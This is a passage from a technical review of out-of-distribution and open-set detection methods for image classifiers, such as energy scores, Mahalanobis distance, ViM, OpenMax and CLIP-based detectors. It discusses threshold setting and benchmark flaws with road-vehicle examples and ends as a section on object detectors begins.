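Liu and colleagues' argument that energy has a firmer basis than softmax confidence is weaker than it sounds. They argue that energy corresponds to the density of the inputs and that training lowers the energy of familiar data. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so a network could add 10 to all three scores for sofas, or for any other input, without changing its loss on anything. Training tends to raise the top score of familiar inputs, but it doesn't require the scores of unfamiliar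 inputs to stay low.

In the small ReLU network that classified objects by length, the log-sum-exp is about 3 for a 4.25-metre car and 18.5 for a 12-metre bus, so an energy detector would rate the bus as much more familiar than the car. Score methods fail whenever an unknown input produces high scores, but they need no retraining, stored data or examples of unknown objects, and they add almost nothing to the running time.

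### Measuring distance between features

A classifier with 512 features and three classes has at least 509 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, attribute some failures of score methods to information that is present in the features but lost when the scores are computed.

Two features are enough to show this. Call them u and v, and suppose the last layer ignores v:

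car = 5u − 8

cyclist = 7

pedestrian = 8 − u/2

The average car has u = 4 and v = 1, which gives scores of 12, 7 and 6. A wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry has u = 4 and v = 3, and it gets the same three scores. Its softmax, top score and energy also match the car's, so every method in the previous table accepts the wardrobe.

A distance method can reject it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features μ of each class from the training data, along with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input with features h to a class is

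d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each squared difference by that feature's variance. Suppose u has a standard deviation of 1 and v of 0.5. For the class "car", the squared distance is then (u − 4)² + (v − 1)²/0.25:

| Input | u, v | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Squared distance to "car" |
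|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average car | 4, 1 | 99% | 12 | 0 |
| Car at an odd angle | 6, 1 | Over 99.99% | 22 | 4 |
| Wardrobe | 4, 3 | 99% | 12 | 16 |

The odd-angled car and the wardrobe are both 2 units from the average car, but cars often differ by that much in u and rarely in v. If car features are normally distributed, a threshold of 6 accepts 95% of cars and rejects the wardrobe, as long as the other class averages are farther away.

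Lee and colleagues also combined distances from several layers of the network, while later researchers mostly use only the features just before the scores. The method also lets developers add a class without retraining the network. If electric scooters become common in a city, for example, developers can average the features of some labelled scooters and update the covariance.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the features of every class follow a normal distribution of the same shape. Müller and Hein examined a network on which the method worked badly, even though that network classified ordinary images more accurately than another on which the method worked well. The lengths of its feature vectors varied, both within and between classes, far more than normal distributions with a shared covariance would allow. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether or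 not they were familiar. This explains why the detector accepted plain black or single-colour images, which cause little activity in the network and so produce short feature vectors. A camera covered in mud might well have the same effect.

They divide every feature vector by its length before calculating the averages, the covariance and the distances, so that only its direction counts. This improved detection consistently across 44 networks, but it discards any information carried by the length. For example, an object at u = 8, v = 2 has a squared distance of 20 from the average car in the original calculation, so the detector rejects it. Because it lies in exactly the same direction as the average car, it looks ordinary after the division.

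Nearest-neighbour detectors do not assume that features follow a normal distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), Sun, Ming and colleagues stored the feature vectors of all the training images, each divided by its length. For a new image, the detector measures the distance to every stored vector and takes the k-th smallest. They used k = 50 for a dataset with ten classes and k = 200 for one with a hundred. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or atypical training image would make any new image near it look familiar.

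Nearest-neighbour distance helps when a class has more than one typical appearance. If cars photographed from the front and from the side form two clusters of features, the class average falls in the gap between them. An object whose features also fall in that gap has a small Mahalanobis distance, even though it is far from every training car. Its distance to its nearest neighbours is therefore large.

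Comparing an input with the stored collection takes more computation when the system has to check many places in an image. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies nearest neighbours to a network that labels a whole street scene, comparing the feature at every location in the network's feature map with a library of reference features. With 8,000 locations and 100,000 reference features, for example, the system would compute 800 million distances per camera frame.

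Both distance methods fail if an unknown object's features fall among those of a known class. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the basic limitation of methods that rely on distances to cluster centres or class prototypes. One example is the dogs that were indistinguishable from cats in the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues. Similarly, if the wardrobe's features had been u = 4.2, v = 1.1, no distance formula could have rejected it without also rejecting most cars.

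### ViM combines the two

Distance in feature space can also miss what the scores would reveal, so Wang and colleagues combined them in a method called Virtual-logit Matching, or ViM. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most. Together these form the *principal space*. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the original recommendation and keeps 1,000 directions for networks with 2,048 or more features.
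2. Take the part of the new input's feature vector that lies outside the principal space. Its length is the *residual*, r.
3. Multiply r by a constant α to get a score for an imaginary extra class. The constant makes the extra score's average over the training data equal to the average top score.
4. Include the extra score in the softmax. The probability of the imaginary class is the ViM score.

In one formula,

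ViM = e^(αr) / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_K + e^(αr))

which ranks inputs in the same order as αr + E(x), the scaled residual plus the energy. Suppose training inputs have an average top score of 12 and an average residual of 2, so that α is 6. The ViM scores are then:

| | Residual 1.5 | Residual 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores 12, 7, 6** | 5% | 99.8% |
| **Scores 6, 1, 0** | 95% | 99.999% |

The car would be in the top left cell. The wardrobe might be in the top right cell, where the residual shows that an input is unfamiliar but the scores do not. In the bottom left cell, the scores are low but the residual is normal.

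The ViM score is useful only for ranking inputs and comparing them with a threshold. It is not the probability that the object is unknown, although it looks like one. For example, an ordinary car with scores of 12, 7 and 6 and the average residual of 2 gets a ViM score of 50%, because α is chosen to make the extra score about equal to the top one.

ViM needs no retraining and no example outliers. It fails when an unknown object has high scores and its features also stay inside the principal space. The residual by itself does poorly on photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, where classes differ subtly. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the residual measures whether features are unusual overall, not which class they resemble.

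### OpenMax and its "unknown" score

OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), added an "unknown" class to the output several years before ViM. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes it as the first deep open-set classifier that didn't need background samples in training.

OpenMax also measures distances, but between lists of class scores rather than features. For each class, it averages the scores of the training examples that the network classified correctly. If the average scores for cars are 12, 7 and 6, the sofa, which scored 6, 1 and 0, is √(6² + 6² + 6²) ≈ 10.4 away from that average.

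To judge whether a distance of 10.4 is far, Bendale and Boult used extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. For each class, they took the 20 largest distances between correctly classified training examples and the class average, and fitted a Weibull distribution to them. This flexible three-parameter curve often describes extremes well. For any new distance, the fitted curve gives a probability w that the input is an outlier from the class. Each class has its own curve because some classes vary much more than others.

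OpenMax then takes a share of each leading class's score, which depends on w, and gives it to the "unknown" class. Suppose w is 0.9 for the sofa, and OpenMax adjusts only the top class:

| Class | Original score | Revised score | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| Cyclist | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Unknown | – | 5.4 | 97.6% |

OpenMax labels the sofa as unknown. In their experiments with a thousand classes, Bendale and Boult adjusted the scores of the ten top-ranked classes, with smaller adjustments for lower-ranked ones. Taken literally, the formula printed in the paper would instead cut the scores of inputs close to the average, which contradicts the explanation around it and is presumably a mistake. OpenMax also rejects an input if even the most likely class has a low probability.

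Distances between lists of scores can detect inputs that energy does not. In a network whose classes include many kinds of fish, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales. A computer-generated image designed to fool the network into answering "hammerhead" may raise only the hammerhead score. In the road example, an input that scored 12, 0 and 0 would have the same energy as the average car, but its distance from the car average would be 9.2.

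Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, measured in the space of scores. But a limit on distance doesn't help with unknown objects whose scores are close to those of a known class. A horse trailer that scored 11, 6 and 5 would be only 1.7 away from the average car, and OpenMax would probably accept it. Bendale and Boult acknowledged this weakness, giving an unfamiliar species of shark as an example. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) also finds that OpenMax copes well with distant unknowns but loses its advantage when they resemble the known classes. It attributes this to OpenMax fitting its curves to the same examples the network trained on, which may be more tightly grouped than new ones. Zhao and colleagues still use OpenMax as one of five baselines.

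### What the detectors store and compute

The network in one of Sun and colleagues' experiments had 10 classes, 512 features and 50,000 training images. For a network of that size, the methods so far would add roughly this much:

| Method | Numbers to store | Multiplications per object |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, top score or energy | None | Almost none |
| OpenMax | 130 | 100 |
| ViM, with 256 principal directions | 131,000 | 131,000 |
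| Mahalanobis distance | 267,000 | 267,000 |
| Nearest neighbours, with an exact search | 25.6 million | 25.6 million |

At four bytes per number, the nearest-neighbour collection takes about 100 megabytes and the Mahalanobis statistics about one. The collection grows with the training set. For 1.3 million images with 2,048 features each, it would take over 10 gigabytes, which is a lot for a computer in a car. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search software can search billions of stored images in milliseconds. Faster search doesn't reduce the memory needed, though developers can do that by compressing the vectors or keeping only a sample of them.

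Benchmarks give little help here. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for example, didn't measure the computing cost or delay of any of their 22 methods.

### Training with sample outliers

A developer who can retrain the network can show it examples of things it shouldn't recognise. One option is to add an extra class for them. Another, called Outlier Exposure, keeps the known classes and trains the network to give them all equal probability when the input is one of these examples. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* describes similar loss functions that use background samples.

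Equal probabilities don't settle the level of the scores. An outlier that scores 6, 6 and 6 satisfies Outlier Exposure perfectly, and so does one that scores 0, 0 and 0, but their log-sum-exps are 7.1 and 1.1. Liu and colleagues therefore trained on the energy directly, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also points out in contrasting the two methods. They added two penalties to the usual loss:

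familiar inputs: max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

sample outliers: max(0, m_out − E(x))²

With margins of m_in = −11 and m_out = −7, a car with an energy of −12 incurs no penalty, and a car at −10 incurs a penalty of 1. An outlier at −9 looks too familiar and incurs a penalty of 4. Training pushes most familiar inputs below −11 and most outliers above −7.

Liu and colleagues took their outliers from a collection of 80 million small images from the web, after removing those that also appeared in the familiar datasets. They adjusted a trained network over ten passes through the training data, with two outliers for every familiar image. Average FPR95 on six sets of unfamiliar images fell from 33% to about 3%. The adjusted network needs no more computation at run time, since only its weights have changed.

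A figure like that depends heavily on whether the outliers in training resemble the unknowns in the test. The network that learned "other" from cups and skyscrapers struggled with hamsters because it had been trained on the wrong outliers. If a road vehicle's network were trained with millions of web images as outliers, those images might include sofas and wardrobes but few pictures of either on wet asphalt at 40 metres. The network could then learn to separate web photographs from road scenes without learning anything about debris.

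Researchers have recently tried to obtain more relevant outliers. Hodge and colleagues describe Dream-Box, which uses an image generator to produce unfamiliar objects that people can inspect, and FodFoM, which combines several large pretrained models to generate images that are similar to the known classes without belonging to them. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, look for outliers in the developer's own unlabelled data. Their system trains a network to produce energies, treats the unlabelled examples with the highest energies as probable unknowns, and trains again with margins like those of Liu and colleagues. They applied it to photographs and to three-dimensional point clouds of objects. They aimed to avoid paying people to label irrelevant examples, so their work doesn't test a detector in operation, but the same idea could work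 on recordings from a vehicle fleet. However, an unknown object that starts with low energy would never enter the set of probable unknowns, so the second round of training would not use it as an outlier.

### Comparing images with words

An image-text model such as CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. A developer can then build a classifier without any further training images by writing "a photo of a car", "a photo of a cyclist" and "a photo of a pedestrian", turning each phrase into a vector, and labeling a new image with the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's.

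For detection, Maximum Concept Matching, which *In or Out?* describes, calculates the cosine similarity between the image and each class name (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles), puts the similarities through a softmax, and uses the top probability as the score. Three invented images show how it behaves:

| Image | Similarity to car, cyclist, pedestrian | Top probability |
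|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.30, 0.20, 0.19 | 35.7% |
| Sofa | 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 33.7% |
| Wardrobe | 0.20, 0.10, 0.09 | 35.7% |

The sofa is about equally unlike all three phrases, so its top probability is close to one third. The probabilities are close together because the similarities are, but a detector only needs their order. The detector misses the wardrobe for the same reason that the ordinary softmax missed the sofa. All the wardrobe's similarities are 0.10 lower than the car's, and the softmax ignores a difference that is the same for every phrase. Using the highest similarity as the score would separate the car (0.30) from the wardrobe (0.20).

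For these models, an "unknown" object can be one they saw often in training. CLIP was almost certainly trained on thousands of pictures of sofas, so a sofa is unknown only because it isn't on the developer's list. This helps with debris on roads, since the model has features that distinguish furniture from vehicles. A developer could also add "a photo of a sofa" to the list as something to reject.

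The text vectors are small and the developer can compute them in advance, but the vehicle has to run the image network, which adds computation if it already has another classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP to sort whole datasets by their distance from the known classes. They report that the text-based measure was unstable across versions of CLIP, so they never relied on it alone. They also caution that CLIP may represent fine distinctions poorly, such as the difference between aircraft variants or a scratch on a familiar part. A model trained on captioned photographs also doesn't directly apply to radar echoes or lidar points.

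### Setting the threshold

All of these methods produce a score, and the developer has to choose a threshold for it. The usual procedure needs only familiar data. The developer runs the detector on labelled examples that the network did not train on and picks the threshold that accepts 95% of them. If familiar objects score high and there are a thousand examples, the threshold goes just above the 50th lowest score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the same rule for nearest neighbours, with the threshold at a chosen quantile of the distances in a reference dataset.

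The examples used to set the threshold need to be ones the network did not train on. Training examples tend to score as more familiar than new ones, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them will reject more than 5% of new objects. With a thousand independent examples, the true acceptance rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%, compared with over 4 points for a hundred.

Zhao and colleagues say that open-set recognition commonly uses a different rule, which sets the threshold at the lowest confidence of any known example. A single blurred or mislabelled image can then determine the threshold for every input, and collecting more data can lower it but never raise it.

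The examples used to set the threshold also have to come from the conditions in the ODD. Suppose the log-sum-exp of known objects in daylight is normally distributed with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.8. A threshold of 9 accepts 95% of them. If the mean drops to 10.5 at dusk and the standard deviation stays the same, that threshold rejects 20% of ordinary cars and cyclists, four times as many as the developer intended. A vehicle whose ODD includes dusk needs dusk recordings among the examples, or a separate threshold for poor light.

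Including examples from conditions outside the ODD causes the opposite error, a threshold that is too low. Suppose half the examples come from dense fog, which the ODD excludes, and known objects in fog score 8 on average. To accept 95% of the mixture, the threshold must drop to about 5.7. The detector then accepts the sofa, which scores 6.0, even on a clear afternoon.

An overall acceptance rate of 95% can also hide the rejection of a rare class. If motorcycles make up 3% of the examples, a threshold can reject every one of them and still accept 95% of all objects. Developers can check the acceptance rate for each class or set separate thresholds, but setting one for motorcycles requires enough motorcycle examples. Combining several detectors can also increase the share of ordinary inputs rejected. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* checks each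 runway image for unusual brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are), and rejects the image if any one of the four is extreme. If each check rejected 1% of ordinary images independently of the others, the four together would reject nearly 4%.

Some methods have settings besides the threshold, and choosing them may require examples of unknown objects. Lee and colleagues criticised ODIN for being tuned on unfamiliar samples, which developers often don't have. Bendale and Boult used a sample of unknown images to choose how many extreme distances and top classes OpenMax should use. They described this as basic calibration, and accepted that nobody can optimise a threshold over all possible unknowns.

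Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the detector's requirement as two numbers, one for each type of error, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Developers can estimate only one of these numbers using familiar data from the right conditions. To estimate the other, they have to test the detector on objects chosen to stand in for the unknown.

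## Controlled experiments on image benchmarks

Researchers usually use images from public collections of labelled photographs to represent unknown inputs. They train a classifier on some classes, test it on a mix of new images from those classes and images from classes it never learned, and compute AUROC and FPR95 from the detector's scores.

Most of the tests use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. In a typical open-set test on CIFAR-10, four of the ten classes serve as unknowns, and researchers average the results over five splits. In a typical out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the unknowns are images of house numbers, textures or landscapes. For ImageNet-1K, the unknowns often come from ImageNet-21K, the larger database that contains it.

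### Better classifiers usually reject better

Vaze, Han and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that a classifier that is good at telling known classes apart also tends to be good at rejecting unknown ones. Across the small datasets, accuracy on known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. On ImageNet, across very different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was almost perfect.

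Deliberately improving the classifier also improved its detection of unknown classes. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, the old baseline of thresholding the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 57.7%. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and softened labels raised it to 82.7%, and using the top score before softmax instead of the top probability added another 0.3 points. ARPL+CS, a specialised method that generates confusing artificial examples during training, rose from its previous 78.2% to 82.5% with the same training improvements. Averaged over six tests, the specialised method and the improved baseline differed by 0.03 points.

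Much of the reported progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better-trained classifiers, and a fair comparison requires the same training for every method. Vaze and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that more accurate networks should have better calibrated probabilities, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But calibration concerns only inputs from known classes, and a network can be perfectly calibrated on cars and cyclists and still classify a sofa as one of them with 99% confidence.

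Later results also limit the rule that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknowns. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared a ResNet that was 76% accurate on ImageNet with two transformers, a newer network design, that were 81% and 82% accurate. The transformers were not noticeably better at detecting unknowns. This may be because most of the detectors were designed for networks like the ResNet.

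### Near and far unknowns

In ImageNet experiments by Vaze and colleagues, the similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones affected AUROC more than the number of unknown classes did. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while replacing 1,000 distant classes with 1,000 closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by five to six points.

Researchers separate near unknowns, which resemble the known classes, from far unknowns, which don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of other objects are near, while handwritten digits and textures are far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is difficult to say what is near, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets of unknowns by how hard detectors had found them. Calling a test set "near" in this grouping therefore doesn't explain why it is hard.

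OpenOOD v1.5 was an attempt to put about 40 methods through the same tests, with separate images for tuning and for the final score. These are some of its AUROC figures for post-hoc detectors:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
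| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method performed best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of a network's activations before scoring, had the best results of any post-hoc method on ImageNet, for both near and far unknowns, but some of the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour method did best on near unknowns for CIFAR-10 but fell below the softmax baseline on near unknowns for ImageNet. A detector chosen for its CIFAR-10 results would therefore have been a poor choice for ImageNet, and neither dataset closely resembles road scenes.

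Progress had also been slower on near unknowns, where the best combination that Zhang and colleagues found, ASH with a classifier trained on mixtures of distorted images, reached 82.2%. They timed the detectors and found that some, including ASH and nearest neighbours, could make the network take many times longer to run.

Their FPR95 figures follow the reversed definition, because they treat unfamiliar images as the positives.

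### Known objects among the supposed unknowns

All these figures assume that the unknown images contain nothing the classifier knows. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the popular test sets for ImageNet-1K and found that this was often untrue:

| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
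| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was in the labels, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. The rest was incidental, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

When a test image labelled unknown shows a known class, such as a zebra, a detector that correctly accepts it is counted as making a false positive. On Places, a flawless detector would reject every truly unknown image, but at the FPR95 threshold it should accept about 95% of the images that show a known class, so its measured FPR95 would be around 57% instead of zero. A weaker network that failed to recognize the known objects would score better.

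Removing the contaminated images more than halved FPR95 in some cases and widened the gaps between detectors. With one pretrained transformer on Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax baseline and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, the better method. SSB-hard is one of the two near sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, so the near column in the table above is probably too pessimistic.

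As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Because the images have class labels, a developer can see which classes a detector fails on. The best combination they tested accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions. That mistake is understandable, but it also accepted 84% of doughnuts (as bagels) and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese (as carbonara). *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

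They also made 17 sets of artificial images that any detector should reject, including plain black, white and grey ones. ViM and two versions of Mahalanobis distance, which did well on natural photographs, each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image. Because cameras get covered or break, these easy tests may be more relevant to a vehicle than the fur seal images are.

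### Training on sample outliers at a larger scale

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks. Methods that did well on one kind of benchmark usually did well on the other, which supports treating the two problems as nearly the same. Top score and energy were the most dependable scoring rules.

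On the small tests, Outlier Exposure looked close to a solution. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and the top score as the detector, average AUROC on six other datasets was 94.4% after ordinary training and 98.6% after training with sample outliers. The results on ImageNet and three collections of birds, cars and aircraft were very different:

| Training | Average AUROC on new classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% |
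| Outlier Exposure with photographs of places | 80.8% |
| Outlier Exposure with 15 million web photographs | 71.1% |

The outliers used in training had made the detector worse. Wang and colleagues measured how far these outliers lay from the unknowns in each test and found that AUROC fell as the distance grew. The 300,000 random images used with CIFAR-10 happened to resemble the test sets, but nobody has found a collection that resembles everything an ImageNet classifier might encounter.

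Pictures of house numbers produced unusual activity in the earliest layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which respond to edges and textures, while held-out CIFAR-10 classes did so only in the later layers. So a detector can do well on a test with very different images just by detecting that they come from another dataset.

### Familiar objects in new conditions

Unlike the standard tests, a full-spectrum test includes covariate shift in the familiar images. Zhang and colleagues added three kinds of altered image to the familiar ImageNet set: photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects; artistic renditions such as sketches and cartoons; and newly collected ordinary photographs. A blurred dog still counts as familiar, so a detector's measured performance falls if it scores the dog as less familiar than an unknown object.

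Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near unknowns. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, not far above guessing. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best combination reached 69.7%.

These rejections are mistakes only if the classifier would have labelled the images correctly. Its accuracy on familiar images fell from 76% to 54% when the altered ones were included, so it was getting many of the altered ones wrong, and rejecting those would have been sensible. Wang and colleagues applied the opposite rule to two of the same sets. In their tests a detector *should* flag a sketch of a dog, and the top score did so with an AUROC of 86.7%. A detector that does well under their rule does badly on the same images under the full-spectrum rule.

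Their compromise is a measure they call outlier-aware accuracy. Accepting an altered image counts as correct only when the class label is right, and rejecting it counts as correct only when the label would have been wrong. For a car in fog, the detector should therefore accept the image if the classifier still outputs "car" and reject it if the output changes to "bus". Averaged over all thresholds, the softmax baseline scored 0.661, the top-score method 0.658 and energy 0.655. This order is the reverse of their AUROC results, though the differences are tiny.

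This measure is closer to what an engineer needs than either fixed rule. It still gives equal weight to a mislabelled car and a missed pedestrian, so a vehicle developer would have to weight the errors by severity.

### Where scores stand in 2026

Large image-text models now score quite high on the traditional ImageNet tests. One popular approach gives a model such as CLIP a long list of *negative labels*, which are words for things outside the known classes, and rejects an image that matches those words better than the class names. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an improved list, with no training on ImageNet images, raised average AUROC from 94.8% to 95.0% and lowered FPR95 from 23.8% to 21.6%.

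The average FPR95 covers a wide range of results, from 1% on iNaturalist plants to 17% on SUN (a set of scenes), 30% on Places and 38% on Textures. The Places figure is strange if about 60% of the images in that set show a known class. The detector rejected 70% of the set, but only about 40% would be truly unknown, so it would have rejected roughly half of the images that show a known class. Many of the known objects are in the background, and a detector that judges the main subject could reasonably ignore them. Still, a small gain on Places may not be an improvement.

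Other recent work also reports small gains among the best methods. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) used a multimodal large language model, which can discuss an image in words, to help identify unknowns. In one ImageNet-1K setting, it reports an FPR95 0.58 points lower and an AUROC 0.18 points higher than an earlier method. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested two detectors that need no class labels, and both improved as the pretrained network got larger.

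*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a much harder test, with unknowns taken from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had checked all 50,000 images in that set and left 2,597 without a known class. Annotators rechecked these with the help of reverse image searches and descriptions written by an AI model. They found that 962 did show a known class and that 980 were too unclear to judge. The remaining 655 became the test set. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

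People had once approved all of these images as examples of a known class, so most are lookalikes. The familiar and unfamiliar images also went through the same collection process, so a detector can't succeed by relying on differences in source.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. The best pairing, a version of Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3-7B (a very large network pretrained without labels), had an FPR95 of 64.4%. For an ordinary ResNet, the best detector accepted 80.2% of the unknowns. With only 655 images, these figures have a margin of error of three or four percentage points.

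Image-text models didn't solve the problem. For at least one of them, even the best of seven simple scores let through 87% of the unknowns. The lowest rate for any combination was 51%, presumably from an image-text model, since no ordinary classifier came close.

NINCO is easier than the new set. For EVA02-L, another large pretrained network, the best FPR95 was 3.8 times as high on the new set as on NINCO, which implies a NINCO figure of about 17% to 21%. Current detectors can therefore reject most unknowns that clearly differ from the known classes, but they still accept most close lookalikes.

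### Has the model already seen the unknowns?

Open-set test scores may not measure how large pretrained models handle the unknown, because a network that has learned from ImageNet-21K or from hundreds of millions of web pictures has probably already seen the test's "unknown" classes, such as fur seals and doughnuts. Vaze and colleagues encountered this problem with a transformer that rejected unknowns better than its accuracy predicted. It had been pretrained on the "unseen" classes. To avoid this overlap in their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they started from a network pretrained on pictures of places.

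Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how much the overlap between ImageNet-21K and NINCO classes matters. They compared a network with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, separately for NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K contains and those it doesn't. The effect of pretraining did not differ substantially between the two groups. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from better features in general, although a class missing from ImageNet-21K may still have close relatives in it.

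Having seen a class in training doesn't guarantee detection either. In the same study, CLIP used without further training did worse on NINCO than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, even though it had learned from a huge collection of web pictures. DINOv3-7B learned from about 1.7 billion images and still accepted 64% of the lookalikes.

The objection matters less for objects like the sofa, which are missing only from the developer's list of classes, because any help from pretraining is then real. But it holds for objects that were also absent from pretraining, such as a type of delivery robot that goes on sale next year, and scores on fur seals and doughnuts are poor evidence of how well a classifier will handle them.

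The best answer is to check how much the pretraining data overlaps with the benchmark and publish the result. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* for a network that processes electrical recordings of the brain. They found 30 of their 206 patients in the pretraining data. These included one of the 17 patients with seizure types that served as unknowns, but none of that patient's seizure recordings were in the pretraining data. The best AUROC on those seizure types was only 66%, so good results on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of signal. An audit like this is much harder for a model pretrained on web pictures, especially if its developer hasn't released them.

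### Why FPR95 isn't a miss rate

A benchmark can also flatter a detector that has learned from unfamiliar images. Researchers commonly fit such a detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the other half. That rules out memorising single pictures, but the detector may simply have learned to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the effect by fitting the same detector on the *other* unfamiliar datasets instead. These are the AUROC figures for a linear detector that reads all of a network's features:

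| | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on half of the test dataset | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Fitted only on other datasets | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| A detector with nothing fitted to unfamiliar data | 89.1% | 80.8% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the fitted detector scored six points worse than the unfitted one when tested on a new dataset. Under the usual test, it would have scored almost 14 points better. Lee and Kang found no such problem when developers tune a single constant on a separate validation set, as under OpenOOD's rules. This criticism therefore doesn't apply to most of the simpler post-hoc detectors.

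A careful benchmark can establish which of two detectors is better for a given classifier, set of images and threshold, but not what share of unknown objects a system will miss in use, because that depends on which unknowns turn up. Suppose a detector mistakenly accepts 5% of easy unknown objects and 90% of hard ones. With the same benchmark score, it would miss 13.5% of the unknowns on a route where nine in ten are easy and 81.5% on a route where nine in ten are hard.

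The number of misses per thousand kilometres also depends on how often unknown objects appear, which no collection of photographs records. Most of the photographs also make recognition easier by showing their subject large and in focus. A car's camera first records a distant sofa as a small patch of pixels, then records it again many times a second as the car gets closer.

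## Experiments with driving scenes and other sensors

Unlike the photographs in a classification benchmark, an image from a vehicle's camera shows a whole street, so an *object detector* has to find the objects before it can label them. It draws a box around each one and gives the box a class and a confidence score.

A detector can fail on an unknown object at several steps. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then give each region a probability for every known class and one for "background". If there is a sofa on the road, the detector may not propose a region around it, may assign that region to the background, or may call the sofa a car. The scoring methods described earlier can help only if the detector outputs a box around the sofa for them to score.

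### Elephants labelled as cows

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, examined how detectors handle objects outside their training classes. The detectors were trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a photo dataset with labels for cows and horses but not elephants. On images of elephants and other new objects, the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN reported a cow with 96% confidence and a horse with 93%.

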